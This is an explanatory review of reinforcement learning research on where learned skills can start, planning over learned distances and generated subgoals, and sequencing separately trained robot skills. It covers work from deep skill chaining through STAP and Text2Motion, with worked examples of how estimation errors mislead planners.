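MiniGrid FourRooms is a grid world of about 19 by 19 squares, with four skills that each take the agent to the centre of one room. Every empty square was a starting state. In the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Bagaria and colleagues used 100 starting states and five skills, such as reaching a door or getting the key. The agent had to work from images in both environments.

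The experiments measured how often the prediction matched the outcome and the share of starting states from which the skill succeeded. Accuracy alone can be misleading because an agent that predicts failure everywhere never practises the skill, which therefore keeps failing as predicted.

Over five training runs, both new methods learned more accurate initiation sets than the ordinary classifier, and their skills worked from more places. The classifier's accuracy fell during training while the skill improved. This can happen because the skills share one network, so practice in some states can improve performance in states that the set excludes. For example, if a skill works from 20% of the starting states and the classifier includes exactly those, the classifier is 100% accurate. If the skill later works from 80% of the starting states and the set doesn't grow, accuracy drops to 40%.

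The error is that the agent trusts the skill too little and refuses to use it when it would have worked. Taking a maximum over estimates tends to produce the opposite error, overestimation. A detector for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't catch the agent's error, because the rooms and images are the same as before. We therefore learn a lot from the experiment about estimates that lag behind a changing skill, but little about new rooms, which it didn't include. The bonus was necessary for good results in *Montezuma's Revenge* but slightly harmful in FourRooms, perhaps because the grid is small enough to explore without it.

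### Choosing where to grip

The next experiment tested whether better initiation sets lead to better skills. In Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms, Bagaria and colleagues trained an arm to open a door, flip a lever and move a sliding knob. Each task had 250 possible starting positions (50 grasps with five arm configurations each). The agent drew a starting position with probability proportional to its estimate plus a count-based bonus, and the simulator moved the arm there.

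Most grasps work on the door, so even choosing at random was competitive. Few grasps work on the lever or the slide, and only the weighted classifier consistently produced success rates above 50% on those two. These results come from four training runs per method.

Success tracked the number of starting positions from which the skill worked, and this number grew with the bonus. Better prediction at the end of training was probably not the reason, because the methods generally converged to similar accuracy. The weighted classifier needed the bonus to succeed on the slide. Adding a bonus to the ordinary classifier greatly improved results on the lever but made them much worse on the door, so the size of the bonus needs tuning. The experimenters chose the best-performing of five values, but a robot that has to get a new task right the first time can't do this.

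### Skills that aim for each other's starting states

An inaccurate initiation set does more damage when another skill uses it as a target. In deep skill chaining, which Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, introduced, the agent builds its skills backwards from a goal:

1. The agent explores with single movements until it has reached the goal a set number of times. It then creates a skill for reaching the goal.
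2. It takes the last few states of each successful run as a first guess at the skill's initiation set. For a fixed number of episodes it runs the skill, labels the outcomes and refines the set, which it then freezes.
3. The frozen set becomes the goal of the next skill. The agent repeats the process until some initiation set contains its starting state.

A kitchen robot would first learn to wipe the table with a sponge in its gripper, then learn to reach states from which wiping succeeds. If its estimate of those states is too broad, the robot learns to arrive with a grip that makes wiping fail, and if the estimate is too narrow, it has to reach a smaller range of states than necessary.

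The selector takes the available option with the highest learned Q-value. Single movements are always available, so the agent can fall back on them where a skill is poor. It did so in some places in the solved mazes. Bagaria and Konidaris describe their method as agnostic to errors in value estimation because classifiers, not values, define the initiation sets. This is true of building the chain, but the selector still chooses by the maximum over learned values, which has the problems described in the previous section.

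Freezing a skill's set fixes the target for the skill before it, but also preserves any mistakes in the set. If the sets keep changing, Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues describe how one shrinking set can make the whole chain of skills fail. When the last skill's set shrinks, the skill before it ends outside that set. That earlier skill then has to learn to reach a different target and fails more often while learning, so its own set shrinks too.

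To solve this, they keep two classifiers for each skill. An optimistic one determines where the agent may start the skill, so the agent still practises in states where success is doubtful. A pessimistic one covers only states where success is very likely, and these states are the target for the preceding skill. They also trained skills that can aim for any chosen point in the target, and in one version gave the agent a learned model of its own movements.

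The tests of these changes used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In a U-shaped maze, the product of the success rates of all the skills in a chain rose with each successive change, including the two classifiers on their own. In two larger mazes, the original method never reached the goal and the improved versions did. That comparison combines several changes, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

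On an open field, aiming for reliable starting states sometimes made the ant overshoot the goal. It chose a target on the far side because the next skill had succeeded from there before. A method that also considered the remaining distance produced more direct paths.

The 2023 experiments again used the ant in a medium-sized maze. Deep skill chaining had solved this maze when its classifiers received only the robot's position, but it failed when they received all 30 numbers that describe the robot's state. Its earlier success had therefore depended on a person choosing the two numbers that mattered. Bagaria and colleagues kept all 30 numbers and changed only how the agent learned its initiation sets. Both of their methods solved the maze quickly and reliably over five runs. The Initiation Value Function had a slightly higher average return, and the weighted classifier varied less between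 runs.

### Learning the estimate again in a new task

When the task changes, an agent can discard its old estimates and learn new ones. *LISPR* (Graves, Jin and Luo, 2020) reuses a finished policy from one task as a skill in a harder one. The agent learns from scratch where the skill works in the new task. Because the policy never changes, the outcomes the agent has already observed there remain valid.

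Their "success predictor" G(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect in the new task if it follows the old policy from state s. The agent also trains a new policy, whose value is V_new(s), and the selector applies a simple rule at every step:

use the old policy if G(s) ≥ V_new(s), otherwise the new one

If both values are exact, the combination's value in every state is at least as high as that of the better policy there. The agent begins with the policy that is better in its starting state and switches only when the other becomes better. If the new policy is optimal, so is the combination.

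Graves and colleagues also state a theorem that improving the new policy can never make the combination worse, but a small example contradicts it. From the doorway, the old policy always reaches the counter but finishes the job only 40% of the time. The new policy always succeeds from the counter, but from the doorway it tries a shortcut that works 30% of the time. The selector uses the old policy at the doorway and the new one at the counter, so the robot always succeeds. If the shortcut improves to 50%, the selector picks the new policy at the doorway, and the robot succeeds only half the time. G and V_new describe the outcome of running one policy to the end, so they omit the value of switching later, which the option value Q(s, o) of the 1999 framework includes.

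Learned values add a further problem. The maximum used in training the new policy tends to make its estimated value too high, as Graves and colleagues acknowledge, so the selector uses the old policy too little. In practice, they compared G with the estimated value of the combination instead, which worked well in their experiments.

In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a space with two or three moving pedestrians. The old policy used only the direction of the goal and often hit pedestrians. With its help, the agent learned to avoid them within 100,000 training updates, compared with up to a million when learning from scratch. Ordinary training with well-tuned random exploration was nearly as effective, so much of the old policy's benefit probably came from exploring in a useful direction.

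Another test moved a two-legged walker from gentle terrain to a course with pits, stairs and obstacles, where its distance sensor gave readings that had never occurred in training. Starting a new network from the old one's weights helped very little with one of the two learning algorithms. Graves and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar readings interfere with this kind of transfer, whereas their agent learns where the old policy fails and stops using it there. They didn't vary the readings separately, so this explanation is a hypothesis. In any case, their agent had four million steps on the new course to learn where the old policy failed.

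### A skill that a change of domain made useless

Matthews, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) came across a similar case by accident in *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They built eight tasks in the dungeon game NetHack and trained a separate policy for each skill the tasks require. In one task, the agent has to blindfold itself with a towel and then cross a room containing Medusa, whose gaze kills. The agent had a skill for walking while blind, but it was trained with blindness caused by a potion, and the game represents the two kinds of blindness differently in the agent's observations.

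The skill was useless in the new task, and by the end of training the selector gave it almost no weight. During the blind walk, the selector instead favoured the skill for putting things on. The experimenters discovered the mismatch only when they looked into this odd preference.

At each step, this selector assigns weights to the skills. It doesn't estimate success or choose actions. Training penalizes the agent's own policy for differing from the skills' weighted average, and also adjusts the weights to match what the agent does. Reward can therefore move the agent away from a bad skill, which then gets less weight. An agent that could only run the original skills, without learning new behaviour, made no significant progress on the Medusa task. Across all eight tasks it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 56% for Hierarchical Kickstarting.

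The correction depends on the agent finding some reward. When Matthews and colleagues gave the agent an additional, irrelevant skill in a task with a locked door, its policy matched the weighted skills almost perfectly but never solved the task. Without reward, training only made the policy and the weights match each other, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that the agent kept repeating the same wrong skills. In general, Hierarchical Kickstarting did better with a useful skill missing than with a useless one added.

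In their 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues still list non-stationarity among the challenges of discovering skills. They also argue that a hierarchy is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the effort of finding it. The same applies to relearning where skills work. Each NetHack agent trained for 200 million steps. The robot among pedestrians made 20 decisions a second and one update for every two steps, so its 100,000 updates correspond to almost three hours of driving, including collisions.

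## Simulation experiments on planning over learned distances and generated subgoals

The skills in the previous experiments each had a fixed purpose, such as opening a door or reaching the centre of a room. An agent can instead have one general skill that takes a desired state as an additional input and tries to reach it. The agent's selector chooses one state after another for the skill to reach, called subgoals, until the agent arrives at its final goal. To choose well, the selector needs an estimate of how many steps separate two states, or of whether the agent can get from one to the other at all. Each estimate concerns a pair of states, and the agent has travelled between only a small fraction of the possible pairs during training. An agent that remembers 1,000 states, for example, has 999,000 ordered pairs to judge.

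### Reading distances from a value function

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, combined a learned skill of this kind with an ordinary route-finding algorithm. Their agent works as follows:

1. It learns to reach many different goals, with a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives and no discounting. If it needs seven steps, its total reward is −7. The value function therefore gives a distance: V(s, g) = −d(s, g), where d is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g.
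2. It takes a sample of observations, usually 1,000, from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. Each observation becomes a node in a graph.
3. It estimates the distance for every ordered pair of nodes. If the estimate is below a cut-off, it adds an edge of that length to the graph. The cut-off was three steps in most experiments.
4. It adds its current state and its goal to the graph and finds the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method.
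5. It uses the skill to head for the first waypoint on the path, and repeats the search as it moves. If the goal is close enough, or if the graph contains no path, it heads straight for the goal.

Dividing the work between the search and the skill makes sense because the skill is reliable over short distances but poor over long ones. In two simple mazes, the agent reached goals more than 100 steps away with only a small drop in success, while the same skill without the search failed at distant goals.

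Proportional errors do less harm when distances are added than when probabilities are multiplied. If every distance is 20% too long, so is every path, and the shortest one is still the shortest. An error of one extra step on every edge can change which path is shortest, because it adds more to paths with many waypoints. The cut-off, like any fixed threshold, also requires estimates of the right size.

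### How one short distance captures the route

Suppose a robot in the hall has to reach the kitchen sink. It remembers three other places: the kitchen doorway, the counter, and a spot in the pantry, on the other side of the wall from the sink. The cut-off is four steps. The value function's estimates are all exact except the one from the pantry to the sink, which doesn't account for the wall.

| From | To | True distance | Estimate |
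|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Doorway | 3 | 3 |
| Doorway | Counter | 3 | 3 |
| Counter | Sink | 3 | 3 |
| Hall | Pantry | 3 | 3 |
| Pantry | Sink | 12 | 2 |

With correct estimates, the graph has no edge from the pantry to the sink, and the robot takes the nine-step route through the doorway. The wrong estimate adds a route through the pantry that appears to take five steps, so the search picks it. Once the robot is in the pantry, the estimated distance to the sink is still two steps, so the robot heads for the wall. Repeating the search doesn't help, because the value function hasn't changed.

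Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a "wormhole". The shortest path is a minimum over many sums of estimates, so it tends to include distances that are too short, just as a maximum tends to select values that are too high. An overestimated distance usually does less harm. It may remove a good edge, but a large graph is likely to contain another route of similar length.

The number of distances the agent could get wrong grows with the square of the number of nodes. If it badly underestimates one distance in 10,000, a graph of 1,000 states has about 100 false shortcuts, while a graph of 100 states has about one. This is a reason to keep the graph small. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, reducing it from 1,000 observations to 100 did not visibly lower the success rate.

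### Distributions, ensembles and the cut-off

Two states with no route between them are infinitely far apart. Each training update sets the estimated distance to one more than the estimate from the next state, so for such a pair the estimate should grow without limit, which an ordinary network can't represent. Eysenbach and colleagues found it hard to train networks whose output they simply limited to a fixed range, so they had the network output a probability for each possible distance, with a last category for "N steps or more". Each update shifts the probabilities up by one step, and the last category collects any probability that would move past it. This is a form of distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the probabilities of different outcomes instead of a single average.

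Their second remedy was an ensemble of three networks with separate weights, trained on the same data. Suppose the three networks estimate the distance between the pantry and the sink as 2, 11 and 14. The average is 9 and the maximum is 14, so the cut-off removes the false edge either way. This may be why the maximum, the more pessimistic choice, worked no better than the average. When the networks shared their early layers to save computing time, their errors became highly correlated and the wormholes came back. A more complex pessimistic rule, which combined the three distributions before calculating a distance, worked poorly.

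The cut-off removes moderate errors that would otherwise make a false route look shorter than the true one. If the estimate from the pantry to the sink were 5, the false route would appear to be 8 long, still shorter than the true route, but a cut-off of 4 would exclude it. The search finds no path if the cut-off is too low and admits more underestimated distances if it is too high. Success depended strongly on the cut-off.

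### Finding the way in familiar and new houses

The main experiments took place in 3D models of houses. The agent moved north, south, east or west, and received only panoramic images of its surroundings and its goal. Eysenbach and colleagues tested goals from 2 to 20 steps away, with 30 pairs of start and goal at each distance and five training runs. An attempt succeeded if the agent came within a metre of the goal in at most 100 steps. Their method succeeded about 90% of the time even at the longer distances, while the success rates of four other methods fell quickly with distance.

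The best of the four, Semi-Parametric Topological Memory, also searches a graph of remembered observations, but it did worse than the new method. Putting its skill for reaching nearby states into the new system didn't change success, which is unusually direct evidence that the selector's estimates made the difference. The new method was better at separating pairs of states that the skill could travel between from pairs that it couldn't, scoring 22% higher on a standard measure of discrimination. The older method had learned its distances from random movement, not from the skill that would follow the route.

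Removing the distributional output made the agent worse than one that moved at random. The ensemble had a smaller effect, raising success by 10–20% for goals at least ten steps away. The search has more chances to include a false shortcut on a longer route, so the ensemble should help most with distant goals.

In a further experiment, the agent trained in 100 houses and was then tested in 22 new ones. It received 1,000 random observations from each new house to build its graph, but it didn't retrain the skill or the distance estimates. It reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away and 40% of goals twenty steps away. Without the search, it reached less than 20% of goals ten steps away and close to none at twenty.

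The learned estimates of short distances evidently carried over to new houses well enough to be useful. If a 20-step journey were equivalent to two independent 10-step journeys, about 64% of attempts would succeed, but only 40% did. False shortcuts could explain the shortfall, but so could a skill that sometimes gets stuck or runs out of time. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Testing a subgoal by trying to reach it

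Every waypoint in these graphs is a place that has been observed. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) instead lets the selector choose any point in the state space. The agents have two or three levels. Each upper level sets a subgoal for the level below, which has at most H actions to reach it.

All the levels learn at the same time, so a missed subgoal may mean only that the lower level needs more practice. To avoid penalizing the subgoal for this, the agent rewrites its records. If the selector chooses the sink and the robot ends up at the counter, the agent records the counter as the chosen subgoal, as if the lower level had succeeded. The selector can then learn, even before the lower level is competent, which sequences of subgoals lead to the final goal.

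Rewriting every record this way would remove all evidence of failure. The selector would learn only about places the robot reached within H actions, and the network would extrapolate its values for everywhere else. If a distant subgoal happened to get a high value, the selector would choose it repeatedly.

Levy and colleagues therefore test some of the subgoals, with a testing rate of 0.3 in their experiments. During a test, the lower levels follow their current policies exactly, without the random variation they normally use for exploration. If they miss, the agent keeps a record with the original subgoal and a penalty of −H. The effect depends on how far away the subgoal is:

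- If even a perfect lower level couldn't reach it in H actions, penalties are the only evidence about it, and its value moves towards −H.
- If the lower level already reaches it reliably, the tests change little.
- If the lower level could learn to reach it but can't yet, its value is a weighted average. With H = 10, nine rewritten records that support a value of −3 and one penalty of −10 give −3.7.

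The last case shows how the method handles a skill that is still improving. The selector learns to favor subgoals the robot can reach now, but an occasional failure doesn't rule out a subgoal the robot could reach later.

In an ablation with three-level agents, leaving out the tests led the upper levels to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in the time allowed. Levy and colleagues found that these subgoals had high values. Penalising every miss, including those caused by exploration, also worked significantly worse than their method. They suggest that this made the selector too cautious. Nearby subgoals are safer when movements are noisy, but the selector then has to learn longer sequences of them.

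The tests mostly catch overestimates, because the selector tends to propose the subgoals with the highest values. The agent partly makes up for this by choosing 20% of its actions, including upper-level subgoals, at random when it isn't running a test. Its values for states it has neither reached nor tested still depend on extrapolation. A failed test in the pantry would lower the value of heading for the sink from there, but it wouldn't show anything about a similar wall in another house. The experiments didn't move trained agents to new mazes.

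The lookup-table version of the method needs no tests. Every value starts very low, and a distant subgoal's value stays low because no update changes it. A neural network lacks this protection because it doesn't reliably keep its starting values.

Testing also requires the agent to act and sometimes fail. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings can't do this, and a physical robot takes time for each attempt.

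### Subgoals that the agent can never reach

The problem becomes sharper when a generative model invents the subgoals. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents of this kind. They call the generated states "targets" and define a target as feasible within τ steps if

P(D ≤ τ) > 0

where D is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the target from its current state with its current policy. Feasibility therefore belongs to a combination of state, policy and target. A target that the agent reaches once in a thousand attempts still counts as feasible, so the definition only rules out hopeless cases.

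The planner scores a target by adding the reward collected on the way to the discounted value of the state where the agent ends up:

reward on the way + γᵏ · V(final state)

Many planners assume that the agent will end up in the target state. If the target is infeasible, the agent ends up somewhere else, and the score is based on a state it never reaches. With no reward on the way, the score is the target's value times γ^k, where k is the number of steps taken. If γ = 0.95, an infeasible state with a value of 1 that appears to be two steps away scores 0.90. A reachable state with a value of 0.9, five steps away, scores about 0.70, so the planner chooses the infeasible one.

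Some infeasible targets don't correspond to any possible state. In the grid games that Zhao and colleagues used, for example, the generator might produce a map with no agent on it. The value network would still return an estimate for such a map, even though the map has no true value.

Other targets are real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. Zhao and colleagues built a game called SwordShieldMonster to study these. The agent has to cross a field of deadly lava, collect a sword and a shield in either order, and then defeat a monster. It can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a state without it. The agent may have visited both states many times, but it can't get from the one with the sword to the one without.

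### Training an evaluator on impossible journeys

Zhao and colleagues added a separate network, the feasibility evaluator, which estimates the probability of each possible number of steps to a target. It uses the same kind of update as the house-navigation agent. The number of steps from a state is one more than from the next state, zero on arrival, and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. Summing the probabilities for 1 to τ steps gives the probability of arriving within τ steps. The evaluator learns from the agent's records and the generator's output, without changing the agent or the generator.

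The choice of training pairs matters as much as the update. Agents commonly learn to reach goals by hindsight relabelling, which takes a state from an episode and treats it as if it had been the goal. If that state always comes from later in the same episode, the evaluator sees only successful journeys. Taking states from anywhere in the episode adds some impossible journeys back to earlier states, but still none to the generator's inventions. Zhao and colleagues added two sources of pairs:

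- **The generator's own proposals.** The evaluator sees the invented states that it will later have to judge.
- **States from other episodes of the same task.** If the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, the evaluator can learn that there is no way from "sword only" to "shield only".

The standard mixture takes half the pairs from within an episode and a quarter from each of the two new sources. The agent doesn't have to attempt the impossible journeys. Each update adds one step to the estimated distance, and because no recorded movement reaches the target, the probability moves into the last category.

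This is an advantage over subgoal testing, but it makes the evaluator depend on the records. If a route exists but the records contain no connected sequence of movements along it, the same updates will tend to make a reachable target look infeasible. Zhao and colleagues warn that wrongly rejecting a feasible target can push the agent towards a riskier one. Training on the additional pairs also leaves less training for nearby, reachable targets, which matter most for navigation.

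### What rejecting targets changed

Each agent trained on 50 maps for 1.5 million steps, and every comparison used 20 training runs. The test maps were new, with lava densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.4 in training. Training episodes could begin almost anywhere, but in the tests the agent began far from the monster and had neither item.

One of the agents, Skipper, connects generated states in a graph and plans over it. In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of its candidate targets were impossible states and about 5% were real states that it could no longer reach. With the evaluator, its distance estimates for both kinds of target had significantly smaller errors, and it chose infeasible targets less often and performed better on the new maps. The most effective training mixture relied on states from other episodes, as expected in a game where picking up an item is irreversible.

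Another agent, LEAP, searches for a short chain of subgoals leading to the goal, and the whole chain fails if any subgoal is infeasible. If each of three subgoals had an independent 8% chance of being infeasible, 22% of chains would contain at least one infeasible subgoal, and the search would raise that share by favouring chains that look shorter than they are. On maps of 12 by 12 squares, LEAP failed so often that Zhao and colleagues switched to 8 by 8 maps to get results they could analyse.

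The evaluator also improved LEAP's performance on new maps, but there the mixture with the generator's proposals worked best, even though irreversible changes were the main difficulty. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better estimates for reachable subgoals. The improvement therefore can't all be due to rejecting bad targets, since the more varied training data also helped the agent judge good ones.

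The other game, RandDistShift, has lava but no items to collect, so the generator's mistakes are impossible states. Skipper already did well on new maps there and improved further with the evaluator. LEAP gained considerably more from the evaluator than it had in SwordShieldMonster. For Skipper, training on the generator's proposals again worked best.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the evaluator to Dyna, an agent that uses imagined movements to train its value function. The agent discarded an update if the evaluator gave the imagined next state less than a 5% chance of following in one step. Dyna's values became more accurate and its performance on the training maps improved in both games. The comparison covered only training performance because agents of this type are by design worse at generalising, according to Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization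 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes the same experiments.

### From mazes to a working kitchen

A planner can exploit underestimated distances in any task where it searches over many estimates and some are badly wrong. How often such errors occur may differ between tasks, and the 3% and 5% figures come from one generator in one small game. There, the experimenters could check every estimate because they could calculate the true distance between any two states, which they couldn't do in a kitchen.

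The new environments also followed the same rules as the training environments. Zhao describes the test maps as novel situations "with consistent dynamics", where lava still kills the agent and a step still moves it one square. In the houses, the agent's movements worked as before, and it received observations of the new rooms in advance. Neither experiment tests a change like the stuck drawer. Three networks trained while a door was open would probably still give similar short distances through it after it jammed.

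Mistakes also have different consequences. An agent that walks to the wrong room can usually walk back, so a bad waypoint in a house mostly wastes time. SwordShieldMonster is more like a kitchen, because some actions make states permanently unreachable, as knocking over a jug of milk would. But its states are simple enough for the agent to check by exact comparison whether it has reached a target.

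With camera images, the agent needs a rule for deciding when two states are similar enough. Zhao and colleagues designed one for DreamerV2, an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. The rule compares the two states' learned representations and their predicted values, rewards and discounts. Preliminary trials on Atari games suggested that each comparison needs its own threshold. Zhao and colleagues implemented the design but lacked the computing power to obtain full results.

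## Simulation experiments on sequencing separately trained robot skills

The agents in the mazes and houses used one general skill for every journey, but a robot arm needs several, such as picking, placing, pulling and pushing. Engineers often train each skill alone so that they can add new ones without retraining the rest, but one skill may then end in a state from which the next was never trained to start. Agia and colleagues designed STAP to handle this problem. It multiplies the skills' success estimates, and their experiments show when that product can be trusted.

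### Training skills one at a time

STAP's robot can pick up an object, place it on something, and pull or push it with an L-shaped hook. Each skill makes a single decision, in which its policy uses the objects' positions and orientations to choose four numbers. A fixed motion routine then uses these numbers to carry out the movement. For picking, the numbers are the three coordinates of the grasp relative to the object and the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. The simulator scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. A pull succeeds if it moves the object at least 5 cm towards the robot, and any skill fails if it causes a collision with an object it doesn't involve.

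Each skill makes 200,000 attempts in training. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses these attempts to learn a policy and a Q-function, which estimates the probability of success for any choice of the four numbers. Agia and colleagues use the same attempts to train a dynamics model, which predicts where all the objects will be after the skill has run. The model predicts a single outcome and is trained to minimise squared error. If a pulled block slides 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right otherwise, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the midpoint, where the block never ends up. Agia and colleagues therefore list unpredictable physics among the method's limitations.

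Given a sequence of skills, the planner searches for the parameters of all of them at once:

1. It draws many candidate plans at random, centred on the parameters that the skills' own policies suggest.
2. It scores each candidate by its product of Q-values, using the dynamics models to predict the later states.
3. It keeps the candidates with the highest products and draws the next round around them.

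After several rounds the robot uses the best plan found. This way of narrowing a random search is called the cross-entropy method.

### A plan with a hook

Suppose a block lies out of reach. The plan is to pick up the hook, pull the block closer, put the hook down and pick up the block. The first skill's training rewarded only a successful grasp, so its policy may favour the middle of the handle, where the hook balances well. With that grip, however, the hook doesn't reach the block. The following numbers are invented to show how the planner compares three grips:

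| Grip on the hook | Pick up hook | Pull block | Last two skills | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the handle | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| End of the handle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Bent end | 0.95 | 0.97 (true rate 0.05) | 0.90 | 0.83 (true rate 0.04) |

A robot that uses the parameters rated best for each skill separately grasps the hook by the middle and gets stuck. STAP predicts how the hook will sit in the gripper after each possible grasp and evaluates the pull from that position. If the middle of the hook and the end of the handle were the only possible grips, STAP would correctly choose the end of the handle.

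The method can fail with the third grip. Suppose the pulling skill was trained only with the hook held by its handle. If the robot takes the hook by the bent end, the pull starts from a state outside the skill's training distribution, so its Q-function has to extrapolate. If it happens to output 0.97, this plan has the highest product, although it almost never works. The plan itself creates the unfamiliar state, as with the sponge gripped by a corner.

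The search can make the problem worse, because if a few first-round candidates use the bent end and get high products, later rounds draw more candidates like them. Starting from the policies' suggestions keeps each skill's parameters close to ones it has used before, but a grasp the first skill has used before can still start the second skill from a state unlike those in its training.

### Accuracy on familiar objects

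To check the product against actual outcomes, Agia and colleagues compared STAP with an "oracle" that ran every candidate plan in the simulator to see whether it worked. Both could try 1,000 candidates. Because the oracle was slow, the comparison covered only two simple tasks, one with the hook and one that involved packing blocks onto a rack. STAP succeeded almost as often as the oracle and planned about 10,000 times faster. Its average predicted success was also close to the actual rate. Choosing the highest of many noisy products tends to inflate the prediction, so this result suggests that the errors were small in the states these plans visited.

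Those states were probably not very demanding, because a robot that ran each skill with its top-rated parameters, without planning ahead, also did well on the two tasks. The agreement is also between averages, so it doesn't show whether the predictions distinguish good plans from bad ones.

The main test had nine tasks, each with 100 random arrangements of the objects. The plans were 4 to 10 skills long, in an order the experimenters supplied. Three tasks required the robot to fetch objects with the hook, three to pack blocks onto a rack, and three to clear obstacles and push a block under the rack. STAP's skills had not been trained on any of these sequences.

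Agia and colleagues compared STAP with Deep Affordance Foresight, an earlier method that also multiplies learned success estimates. It learns its estimates and dynamics models together while practising long tasks. The researchers trained a separate version on each of the nine tasks, gave it the same order of skills and improved its search. Every model had 48 hours of training. They expected the earlier method to do at least as well as STAP because it had practised the tasks used in the test. STAP did about as well on four tasks, better on two of the pushing tasks and worse on the other three.

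They then tested each version of the earlier method on the other two tasks in its group. The method matched STAP on two of the nine tasks and had relatively low success on the rest, so what it learned in one long task often did not carry over to a similar one. STAP's estimates carried over better, but only to new combinations of familiar situations. Agia and colleagues say training must include at least some of the states that will occur in later tasks.

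### Blocks in unfamiliar poses

The test with distractor blocks was designed to break this condition. The robot had to put a fixed number of objects on the rack and could choose which ones, including blocks that were tipped over or in other untrained poses. A separate task planner proposed which objects to move, and STAP estimated whether each plan would work. A falsely high Q-value for a tipped block could therefore make the robot choose it over an upright one.

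Agia and colleagues added an uncertainty estimate called SCOD, short for "sketching curvature for out-of-distribution detection". It turns each Q-value into a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. The principle is easiest to see in a tiny model with two weights:

Q = w₁ · distance + w₂ · tilt

If every block in training stood upright, tilt was always 0. The data then determine w₁ but not w₂, which could have any value without changing the predictions on the training data. The output for a tipped block does depend on w₂, so its uncertainty is high. SCOD applies the same idea to a network with thousands of weights. It stores a compressed summary of which changes to the weights would affect the outputs on the training data, and uses it to work out how much the other changes could alter the output for a new input.

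In each round of the search, the planner discards the n plans with the most uncertain Q-values and chooses the plan with the highest product of Q-values from the rest. On the packing problem, the planner succeeded far more often with this filter than the versions without it. On a hook problem without distractors, plain STAP succeeded 97% of the time, and adding the filter lowered this slightly.

The filter's fixed quota may explain the loss. Suppose there are ten plans and n is 3. If four plans use tipped blocks, one of them remains after filtering and may still have the highest product. If all ten are ordinary, the filter still discards three, possibly including the best. The packing problem suited the filter because the robot could pack an upright block instead of a tipped one. If a person had asked specifically for the tipped block, discarding uncertain plans would not have taught the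 robot how to handle it.

SCOD works with skills that are already trained, but it needs a lot of memory and computation and slows the planner down. Agia and colleagues suggest a faster alternative, which is to train several Q-functions and compare them, but this changes how the skills learn. They also describe a version of STAP that multiplies pessimistic estimates instead of discarding a fixed number of plans.

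### Screening a language model's proposals

A conventional task planner follows explicit rules, so it won't plan for the robot to put down a dish it isn't holding. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a language model, which accepts ordinary instructions but sometimes proposes nonsensical steps such as picking up the table. The skills had never been trained on such steps, and the Q-values for some of these steps were wrongly high. The planner then selected impossible skills, and the robot's control software failed when it tried to run them.

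Text2Motion first has the language model turn the instruction into a condition that the planner can check, such as two boxes being on the rack. The language model then proposes five complete sequences of skills. STAP finds parameters for each sequence and predicts the outcome, and the planner picks the sequence with the highest product of Q-values among those that reach the goal and pass a filter. If none qualifies, the planner scores five proposals for the next skill by multiplying the language model's relevance score for each by the skill's Q-value. It adds the best one to the plan and tries complete sequences again from the predicted state. Planning finishes before the robot moves. After each skill, the robot recalculates the remaining parameters from the state it has actually reached, which limits the harm from errors in the dynamics models.

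Lin and colleagues found that the planner could ignore a much more feasible skill when the language model gave another skill a slightly higher relevance score. They therefore also flattened the relevance scores before multiplying.

The filter uses eight Q-functions per skill, all trained on the same data. It rejects a proposed skill if the variance of their outputs reaches a threshold, which is 0.10 for picking and pulling, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. To set the thresholds, Lin and colleagues generated 100,000 impossible combinations of states and actions for each skill, which they didn't have to simulate because they knew all of them would fail. The variance on these combinations was about ten times as large as on the training data, so a threshold could be set between the two.

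Suppose seven of the eight networks estimate a grasp's chance of success at 0.9 and one estimates it at 0.1. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.07, so the grasp passes. If all eight make the same mistake, the variance is close to 0 and the grasp passes too. The filter is also least effective against the largest overestimates, because numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is below 0.10 whenever m is above about 0.89. If the networks' outputs stay between 0 and 1, the filter can never reject a grasp with an average estimate above about 0.89, however unfamiliar the situation.

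### How much the filter explains

Lin and colleagues tested Text2Motion on six tabletop tasks, each in ten random arrangements. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for versions of two earlier language-based planners, SayCan and Inner Monologue. Ahn and colleagues developed SayCan for their kitchen robot, and Inner Monologue is a similar method that also gives the language model feedback on what has happened so far. Both choose one skill at a time without looking further ahead.

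Lin and colleagues gave the earlier planners the same filter and skills as Text2Motion, so the filter doesn't explain this gap. They didn't test Text2Motion without the filter, which leaves its contribution there unknown. STAP's packing test is better evidence that filtering can help, because it compared planners with and without a filter.

Most of Text2Motion's advantage over the earlier planners seems to come from checking whole sequences. On the first two tasks, the instruction nearly listed the right steps. The earlier planners completed 50–80% of the subgoals but succeeded at most 20% of the time, because an early choice, such as where to grip the hook, made a later step fail. They did worse even though they could retry a skill or choose a different one during execution, while Text2Motion could not change its order of skills.

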